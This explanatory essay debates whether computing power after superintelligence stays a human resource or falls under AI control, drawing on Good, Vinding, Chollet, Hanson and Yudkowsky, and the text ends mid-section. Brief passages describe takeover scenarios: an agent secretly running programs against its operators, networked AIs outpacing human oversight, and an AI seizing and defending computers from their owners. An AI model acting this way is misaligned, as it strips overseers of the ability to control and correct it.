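# Computing power after AI surpasses human intelligence: a shared human resource, or one held by AI systems?

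## The question and the terms it needs

Computing power is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. It has grown for decades as engineers have made chips faster and companies have installed more of them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who gains from this growth if machines become more intelligent than people. Some expect humanity as a whole to become more capable, while others expect people to depend on machines that an AI system, or the few people who direct it, could come to control.

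Suppose a manufacturer releases a chip twice as fast as last year's. Engineers use it to simulate bridges, hospitals use it to read scans, and an AI company uses it to build a better model. Optimists say the chip makes everyone more capable, because what people can do has always depended on their tools and on one another, and the chip is one more tool. Their opponents say the new ability belongs to whoever directs the chips, which today means companies and governments but might later mean an AI system.

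Much of the opponents' case goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid growth of machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that human intelligence "would be left far behind".

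Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Most writers now use the term superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2014, for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Superintelligence is a level of ability, which AI could reach through an intelligence explosion or more gradually. Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine could therefore meet it and still achieve less than ten thousand engineers with their laboratories, libraries and computers, and optimists base their case on this possibility.

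### Compute and its units

People who work on AI call computing capacity "compute", and mostly mean the chips that train and run AI models. The basic measure is the number of operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a chip can do in a second. Chips differ widely, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on short, 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can do 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half. These figures reflect specifications rather than measured performance. Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, so two sets of chips with the same total may not do a given job equally well.

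Companies often report electrical power instead, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, and the computing it supports depends on the age of the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a gigawatt runs nearly 700,000 of them. A gigawatt used for newer GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Companies may also differ in whether they count the power for cooling and the rest of the building or only for the computers. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of over 15 million, which need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

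AI developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes training as an expensive one-time job and inference as a round-the-clock demand that rises with every user and query.

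Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models. About 80% of this combined spending went toward models that customers could not yet use. Running capacity matters as much as training in the dispute because a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, but the number of copies working at any moment depends on the chips available to run them.

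### Four relations to a computer

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, quotes Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, as saying that whoever controls the data centre controls how AI gets applied. "Controls" could mean at least four things here: owning the computer, using it, having operational control of it, or having effective control of it. The data centre Moore had in mind is a good example of how these differ.

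Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built it to train its Grok model, and Musk later merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. In May 2026, SpaceX leased all of the site's computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. According to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*, the site houses more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and gave Anthropic 300 megawatts of new capacity.

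SpaceX *owns* Colossus 1. It may lease the machines and collect rent, but it cannot use them for Grok during the lease. This split between owner and user is normal in the industry. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. At the end of 2025, five very large data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could trace.

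Anthropic *uses* Colossus 1 as a tenant, and a tenancy can be short. SpaceX's share-offering documents described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2. According to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026), Musk then explained that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, after which either side could leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX had asked for the short term so that it could take the machines back if it needed them. According to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Reuters found the same notice period in Anthropic's draft prospectus in September.

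*Operational control* is the practical ability to decide what runs on a computer and to see, change or stop it. Anthropic and SpaceX divide this control at Colossus 1. Anthropic chooses which of its models run there and for which customers. SpaceX supplies the electricity and staff, and could presumably switch the site off, but it is less clear whether it would have the right to. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg did not find this clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract contains it. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would judge what counts as harm.

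A developer may have even less say over the chips that run its model when a cloud company offers the model through its own service. Epoch AI points out that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

*Effective control* is operational control whose holder could bear the consequences of stopping the machines. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed several agreements for computing capacity with SpaceX's AI business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which values the agreements at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The Tech Portal puts the operating loss of SpaceX's AI division at nearly $2.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026. At the full monthly rate, if SpaceX ended these agreements and had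 no other use for the chips, it would forgo more in a month than the division lost in that quarter.

Either company can end the lease on 90 days' notice, but doing so would hurt both. Anthropic took the lease because it could not keep up with demand, and large data centres can take years to build.

Between two companies this is ordinary commercial dependence. It would be more serious if hospitals, banks and power grids were in Anthropic's position, relying on machines that AI systems run. People might still own every one of those machines and be able to switch them off, yet lose effective control without anyone taking it, because they could not accept the consequences of a shutdown.

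An AI system could gain power over a computer without owning or renting it. AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps to pursue a goal, can already start and stop programs. An agent that did this against its operators' wishes and hid it would have taken some operational control, even though the computer's ownership had not changed. Ownership figures alone therefore cannot show whether there has been a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible.

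### What people can share

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. An hour on a chip is rival. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, and Epoch AI leaves them out when it estimates the compute of Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, because DeepMind cannot use them at the same time. An algorithm is non-rival, because once someone has worked out a quicker way to train a model, every developer can use the method at the same time.

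An AI model has something of both, because copying its file costs little but every copy needs chips to run on. In early 2026, Claude's customers, including those who paid, faced message caps and slowdowns at peak hours, Tom's Hardware reports. One customer's use of Claude took up chip time that another customer wanted, though it didn't wear out the model. When Anthropic secured the Colossus lease, it doubled the usage limits on its coding tool for paid plans and dropped the peak-hour caps for two kinds of subscriber, CNA reports.

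Compute is rival, but its supply can grow. Companies build more every year, and some of it stands idle, as part of Colossus 1 did before SpaceX found a tenant. Companies can also restrict access to non-rival things by keeping an algorithm secret or refusing to release a model. But the distinction between rival and non-rival things still limits a common argument for optimism. Published knowledge can spread to everyone without anyone giving it up, while a chip-hour used for one task is unavailable for another, so somebody has to decide who gets it.

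Calling computing power a "shared resource" can therefore mean several things. One is common ownership, where the public or a cooperative owns the machines. Another is wide access, where many people may use the machines regardless of who owns them. A third is wide benefit, where many people live better because of what the machines do. A patient cured by a computer-designed drug, for example, has benefited from compute without owning it or having access to it.

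Colossus 1 is not common property. It offers fairly wide access, since members of the public can use Claude within limits and at prices that Anthropic sets. Whether it brings wide benefit depends on what they use Claude for. Public ownership would not guarantee access either, since a state may own a supercomputer for designing weapons and let almost none of its citizens use it. A company can also withdraw access it has granted. The hundreds of millions of people who use AI are good evidence of wide access, but their number doesn't show who could switch the machines off.

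### The optimistic case in three premises

Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* is one of the fuller statements of the optimistic case. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which he says depends heavily on technology and culture as well as brainpower. Better machines have so far increased what people can achieve. He sees no clear reason why another agent controlling the same technology should achieve vastly more than people who use it.

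Vinding does not set the case out in numbered steps, but it needs three premises:

1. Human ability lies in society together with its tools, far more than in individual brains.
2. Growth in AI adds to those tools.
3. The tools stay answerable to people.

If all three premises hold, more computing power makes humanity more capable, and no single AI leaves humanity behind, because each AI is part of what humanity has to work with. Without the first premise, the relevant comparison would be Good's, between the machine and the cleverest person. Without the second, AI might advance quickly by itself, while people, even well-equipped ones, only slowed it down.

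The third premise matters more than it seems to. Vinding mostly takes it for granted. He finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" another agent taking control of the world's technology, since so many people cooperate in running it. But he compares an AI that has the tools with people who also have them. If an AI took the tools away, then on the first premise people would lose most of their ability. The truer the first premise is, the more damage would follow if the third failed. Good saw the need for a similar premise when he asked for a docile machine.

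"Answerable to people" is also vague. Machines that answer to five executives would satisfy the premise, but that would give little comfort to everyone else. An optimist who wants humanity as a whole to gain has to say which people the machines answer to, and what those people could do if the machines stopped serving them.

The sections that follow test the premises in this order, starting with the claim that human ability lies mainly outside the individual head.

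## The argument that intelligence belongs to civilization and its tools

The claim that human ability lies in society and its tools follows fairly directly from Vinding's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Anything that helps someone achieve a goal then counts toward it, whether or not it sits inside a skull. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, examines Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024) and draws five kinds of tool from it:

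- cognitive tools, such as the brain's processes for recognising faces or handling language;
- anatomical tools, such as vocal cords;
- physical tools, meaning devices of every sort;
- cultural tools, which are the language and ideas that people take over from those around them;
- societal tools, meaning the specialised economy, in which nobody could build a laptop or even a pencil alone but almost anyone can buy one.

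Only the cognitive tools belong to the brain, and Vinding thinks they achieve little by themselves. He compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and concludes that they "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans do have a much greater capacity for accumulating information, mostly through language. Millions of people used that capacity together to work out mathematics and reach the moon, and Vinding thinks we mistakenly credit these achievements to individual brains.

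*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) reserves "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and uses "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. In these terms, Vinding's claim is that most of what sets humanity apart is techne.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a similar argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that human intelligence is largely "externalized" and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted much of Chollet's argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

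Chollet wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human behaviour, though he admitted that such evidence is scarce. He argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself.

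### Companies that already improve themselves

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, made a related argument in a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes at length. Naam thought that greater-than-human intelligences already existed, in the form of groups of people working with software and large stores of knowledge. His main example was the chip maker Intel, which used large teams of people and computers to design its next processors. Those processors made Intel's own computers faster, so its engineers could run better simulations and leave more of the work to software when they designed the next generation.

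Intel was therefore improving its own means of improvement, as Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. But this did not produce runaway growth. Naam noted that Google's revenue, workforce and number of servers were growing more slowly in percentage terms than they once had, and that the same was true of Intel and most large technology companies. He argued that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback usually slows it. Vinding adds that even the largest company is a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents began writing software, he expects that hardware and energy would soon limit them.

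Naam's choice of measure is open to question. A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) objected that the combined intelligence of Intel's people and processors was growing exponentially, because the processors and working methods kept improving. A company's revenue can level off while its ability to design chips continues to grow.

Intel's loop also differs from the one Good described. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay from late 2026 whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the rails for new lines. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion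 is very common, but the essay's author knows of no case of strong recursion and sees almost no evidence of it inside the AI companies today.

Intel is a clear case of weak recursion, because engineers chose what to build at every stage of the loop. It is good evidence that a self-improving organisation need not cause an intelligence explosion, but much weaker evidence about machines that could improve themselves without engineers, which are the kind Good worried about.

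### The UberTool experiment

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson approached the same question by imagining an investor. He was writing at the start of a blog exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can form a circle in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, all its tools may improve together very quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

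He then asked his readers to consider a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. What would it take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working?

Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying the UberTool idea. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. He understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people did, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to make better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.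 Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, since most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, it is reasonable to fear that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, could improve itself and take over.

Hanson's explanation is consistent with Vinding's, but he also listed conditions under which he would expect it to fail. One competitor is more likely to dominate the rest when, for example, resources differ greatly or early wins make later wins easier. Leaks of information and shared standards make dominance less likely because they let rivals copy the leader. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought that this, together with cumulative advantage,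 explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. People still had to learn Engelbart's tools, think with them and write the next version, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program might not have to wait for people to do this work.

### Newer versions of the argument

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a research team at Google, apply the argument to AI agents in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the accounting system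 worked anyway.

They expect AI to continue this sequence, with billions of people and eventually trillions of agents working in shifting combinations. Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In earlier work on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found that these steps resemble a debate in which different perspectives question and correct one another. When they strengthened this debate, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The behaviour increased when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

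But a debate inside a single model is a "society" with no people in it. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies separate tasks and recombine the results. If intelligence is social, as they argue, machines could make up the whole society. Their evidence counts against a lone, monolithic mind, but it gives less reason to think that people will remain essential to the group. Their statement that humans stay in the loop seems more like a recommendation than a conclusion from their findings.

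Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have capabilities that no person has alone. One of his examples was Japan's postwar Kaizen system. Factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own step without needing to understand the whole car.

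### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued that Chollet's reasons do not rule out an intelligence explosion, though he did not try to prove that one will happen. He asked of several of them whether the same argument would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, their groups and their surroundings, yet only humans have built rockets and walked on the moon. The failure of clever individuals to take over the world is also weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the range among humans is little guide to what a machine could do.

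Vinding answers the chimpanzee comparison by attributing the moon landing to millions of cooperating people. But the capacity to accumulate information through language is itself a feature of human brains, and no amount of schooling gives it to a chimpanzee. A difference that Vinding calls humble in the individual therefore led to an enormous difference between human and chimpanzee societies, and another such difference might do the same. Yudkowsky noted that people have to teach every newborn from scratch, while software can copy its knowledge.

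Chollet also denied that there is such a thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which in his wording states that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the world presents us with only the orderly ones, and he illustrated this with a rule for predicting coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's Rule of Succession puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

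(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. If the coin is fair, the rule does slightly worse than always giving heads a probability of one half. If the coin is biased, the rule's estimate gets close to the bias within a few hundred flips, whatever the bias is. The rule can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person would see quickly. So a person is a more general predictor than the rule, and the rule is more general than a fixed guess, even though none of them can handle every sequence. The theorem leaves open whether a machine could be more general than a person, and a more general learner might need less of civilization's stored know-how.

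Yudkowsky's best evidence came from the game of Go. Human skill at Go is externalised in Chollet's sense, since it lies in centuries of recorded games and in masters who teach children. Yudkowsky thought that even the most talented person could not beat a professional of the lowest rank if they had to invent the game's strategy alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo program started from a record of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human. Anyone who claims that no single system can far surpass what civilization has achieved with great effort has to explain this case, as well as the chess computer Deep Blue.

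Yudkowsky also cited a chess match between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and "the World", a team of thousands who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech connects them so slowly. If so, an AI might need far less than a thousand times the processing power of one brain to defeat a thousand people.

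This is a single match, and chess favours the individual because a player has to choose one move at a time, and a thousand people cannot each work out a thousandth of it. Engineers designing a processor, by contrast, can divide it into parts and test many of them separately. Firms exist largely to make that division work. It is also unclear whether machines would combine their efforts much better than people do. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam later doubted that swarms of AI agents are as effective as many people believe. If he is right, some of the ability lost when people work in groups is lost to coordination itself, and machines would lose some too.

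Chollet claimed that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster inside a simulation, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. They would waste much of the gain waiting for their programs to run, but Yudkowsky thought progress might still be fifty times faster. He guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up their work at most fivefold. These guesses help clarify his disagreement with Vinding. Both expect other bottlenecks to appear. Vinding thinks they would soon return us to the ordinary work of growing an economy, while Yudkowsky expects a great deal to happen first.

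Another part of the argument is that civilization has been improving itself for a long time without disaster. Yudkowsky agreed that positive feedback is everywhere, but he thought its speed mattered more. Neutrons releasing more neutrons in a nuclear bomb are also positive feedback, and they are no less dangerous because investments compound too. He called this kind of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". The objection is fair, but it only removes a reason for calm. Showing that AI would improve itself dangerously fast takes separate evidence. Chollet held that progress has been roughly linear, which Yudkowsky disputed.

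### From Go to an economy

AlphaGo Zero's success may not carry over to the work of a civilization, because Go is unusually easy to learn alone. The rules fit on a page, a computer can play a whole game without any input from the outside world, and the final position determines the winner. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes this point about AlphaZero, a related program that mastered chess after four hours of training. Software can attempt a game potentially billions of times, which it can't do with most real-world tasks.

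Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), calls a field "highly verifiable" if machines can produce unlimited training data and check answers with near-perfect reliability, without waiting for people or physical processes. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics. Most of an economy is not highly verifiable. A company cannot build a power station a million times to learn from its mistakes. It waits years to learn whether building the station was a good idea, and may never find out whether another site would have been better.

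Still, AI has advanced well beyond board games since 2017. Naam mentions OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, because he thinks both fields reward working persistently through many fairly easy discoveries.

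The results from actual research work are less impressive. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data on tasks that its researchers gave to models. On tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement over the first seven months of 2026. An AI that conducted research by itself would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months, and its errors would accumulate. Running a business or a country would require even longer sequences, and feedback would often be slower and harder to interpret.

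Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the AI industry has turned from a broad search for general intelligence toward coding and AI research. Because companies chose to focus on these fields, rapid progress in them may overstate what the same models can do elsewhere.

Go therefore refutes the strongest form of Chollet's claim, that one system can never outdo the accumulated work of many people. Mathematics suggests that there are exceptions outside games too. Neither comes close to showing that an AI could run an economy alone, and on present evidence Vinding is right that society's abilities are much harder to replace than any individual's. It is harder to say how long this will remain true, because the range of tasks whose results a computer can check keeps growing.

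### What the machine has to beat

Several of these disputes are partly about what to compare with what. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included groups as well as individual minds. He defined a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. The smaller intellects could be people, machines or both. For example, he imagined a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population, where so many exceptionally talented people would be alive at once that new ideas would appear very quickly.

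By this definition, Intel is a collective intelligence but not a superintelligence. Bostrom measures superintelligence against the best that exists today, which already includes firms and nations. He allowed that present-day humanity might count as approaching superintelligence relative to the people of the Pleistocene. Naam and Weyl use a lower standard, under which a group qualifies if it can do what no unaided person can. They can therefore say that superintelligence is all around us, while Bostrom says it has yet to arrive, even if all three are right about what Intel can do.

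AlphaGo Zero shows how much the choice of unit matters. It was clearly better than the best human player, and also better than the whole human tradition of Go, which is the comparison Yudkowsky wanted. But if the unit is humanity with all its tools, AlphaGo Zero is part of that unit and did not beat it. DeepMind's engineers wrote the program and ran it on chips that other people had made, so its victory is a human achievement.

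The same reasoning would apply to any AI, however powerful. If every machine counts as one of humanity's tools, no machine can ever surpass humanity, because any ability it gains counts as humanity's too. The optimistic claim is then true by definition and can't help us predict the future. To be worth debating, it has to compare an AI, with the computers it can actually use, against people with the computers they can actually use. Yudkowsky questioned Chollet's emphasis on "individual" intelligence on related grounds, arguing that a hundred AI agents coherently pursuing one goal would affect us much as a single agent would.

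### Whom the tools obey

Which side a computer belongs to depends on whose instructions it follows, and the tool argument does not establish that. The question did not arise in Naam's example because Intel's design computers ran the jobs its engineers gave them, so Intel benefited from any improvement in the computers.

Naam is less relaxed about the companies themselves. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, he described corporations as "semi-autonomous" superhuman intelligences that work toward their own growth. But he also pointed out that corporations keep providing him with useful things, and that people have built defences against harmful technology, such as firewalls and spam filters. Dvorsky replied that a superintelligent machine could hack those defences or turn them to its own use. The two cases also differ because a corporation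 acts through its employees, who can refuse or resign, while a sufficiently automated system would not need them.

More recent writers partly recognise the problem. Weyl warned that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. That is a reason to keep them connected to people, but he assumes that they can be separated. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems that check those of companies and of other branches of government, since no concentration of intelligence "should regulate itself". They present these checks as something people still have to build.

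Collective intelligence could also develop among machines, without people. J. Storrs Hall, whose work Sotala discusses, thought that a single AI would do best by cooperating and trading with others. But he expected networked AIs to communicate too fast for humans to oversee in real time, and he sketched an AI community that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy suggested that an AI could instead take part in human society and gradually gain most of the power in it, as some people have done. Both scenarios are speculative, but they are compatible with what Vinding and Chollet say about where ability lies.

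Hanson (2022) observes in *Foom update* that people have usually waited for concrete examples of powerful things before working out how to control them. Nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars. Waiting has often been sensible, but it depends on people still being able to correct the tool after seeing what it does. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave a reason why mistakes might be harder to correct with computing power, which is rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. An AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs, and presumably against their owners too.

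## Whether networked human intelligence compounds exponentially

If human ability lies in society and its tools, it should grow as more people join and connect with one another. Some optimists expect this growth to be exponential. If so, a well-connected humanity might keep up even with machines that improve themselves. To test that, we need to know how human ability grows as people become more connected.

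A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. A library that adds 1,000 books a year grows linearly, while one that adds 5% a year grows exponentially and doubles about every 14 years. In hyperbolic growth the percentage keeps rising, so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity passes every finite level before year 20.

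*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, discusses a single equation that covers all three cases:

dA/dt = k A^r

Here A is the level of ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. Growth is linear if r is 0, exponential if r is 1, and hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. Values between 0 and 1 give growth between linear and exponential. If r is one half, for example, A grows with the square of time.

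A hyperbola can closely fit a stretch of history, but it must eventually fail because real quantities don't reach infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model in which world population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Linear science and exponential GDP

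Chollet claimed that civilization's long effort to improve itself has produced only "measurably linear progress" in solving problems. He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly on nearly every measure for decades. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he said that the growing number of scientific papers measures the resources science consumes rather than its progress.

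Yudkowsky replied, in the essay MIRI published, that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. An economy can keep growing exponentially only if every necessary input keeps up or people find a way around those that don't. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, though, and blamed human bureaucracies for its slow pace.

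They were measuring different things, so both men could be right about the same century. GDP is the market value of what an economy produces, and it rises with more workers and machines as well as with better ideas. Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries. Suppose scientists make one major discovery every decade, and each one raises output by a tenth. The number of discoveries then grows linearly while output grows exponentially.

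Whether growth is linear or exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold every decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to show that there may be no fact about which description is better. Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

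### What the network laws count

A popular argument for faster-than-linear growth comes from telecommunications. Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its membership. A network of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000. The computer scientist David P. Reed counted possible groups instead of pairs. Each new member doubles the number of possible groups, so under Reed's law the value grows with 2^n.

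*A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) calls both rules overestimates and proposes n log n instead. Its main criticism, quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), is that Metcalfe and Reed treat all connections or groups as equally valuable. The logarithm appears if a member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the best one, the third a third as much, and so on. All of one member's contacts are then worth roughly log n, so the total for n members is roughly n log n.

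| Rule | Value grows with | Effect of going from 1,000 to 2,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalfe's law | n² | 4 times |
| Reed's law | 2^n | 2^1,000 times, a number with 302 digits |
| Odlyzko and colleagues' rule | n log n | about 2.2 times |

The rules also give different results for mergers. If two networks of 1,048,576 members each merge, the combined network is worth twice the total value of the two separate networks under Metcalfe's law, but only 5% more than that total under the n log n rule.

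Metcalfe, in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, replied that nobody, including his critics, had fitted any of these curves to real networks. He called his law "a vision thing" that applied mostly to small networks approaching critical mass. The web essay *Metcalfe’s Law* holds that later data on Facebook and Tencent fit the law well. Those data concern the companies' value, which can rise because advertisers want a large audience, even if users solve no more problems than before.

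The number of links between people doesn't measure their ability to solve problems. If 1,000 chemists are testing compounds for a new battery and another 1,000 join them, the number of possible pairs quadruples, but the laboratory can test only about twice as many compounds a day. Better communication helps the chemists avoid repeating one another's work and spreads good results sooner, but it also takes time and can spread mistakes. Most of the new pairs will never exchange a message, because each chemist has time for only a few dozen colleagues.

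Even if Metcalfe's law were correct, a network's value would grow exponentially over time only if its membership did. If a network gains 1,000 members every year, its value under the law grows with the square of the number of years, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If membership grows by 10% a year instead, the value grows exponentially, by 21% a year. But membership cannot keep growing exponentially once the network includes most of humanity. Under Reed's law, even a constant number of new members each year would produce exponential growth, but that law is the least credible of the rules.

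### Small groups, cities and islands

Psychologists have tested whether groups have an intelligence of their own. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in performance. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated only weakly with this factor, at about 0.15. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

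Two teams challenged these results in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies and found little support for a single factor. They thought artefacts, such as a few groups making hardly any effort, could make it look as if there were one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the expected effect.

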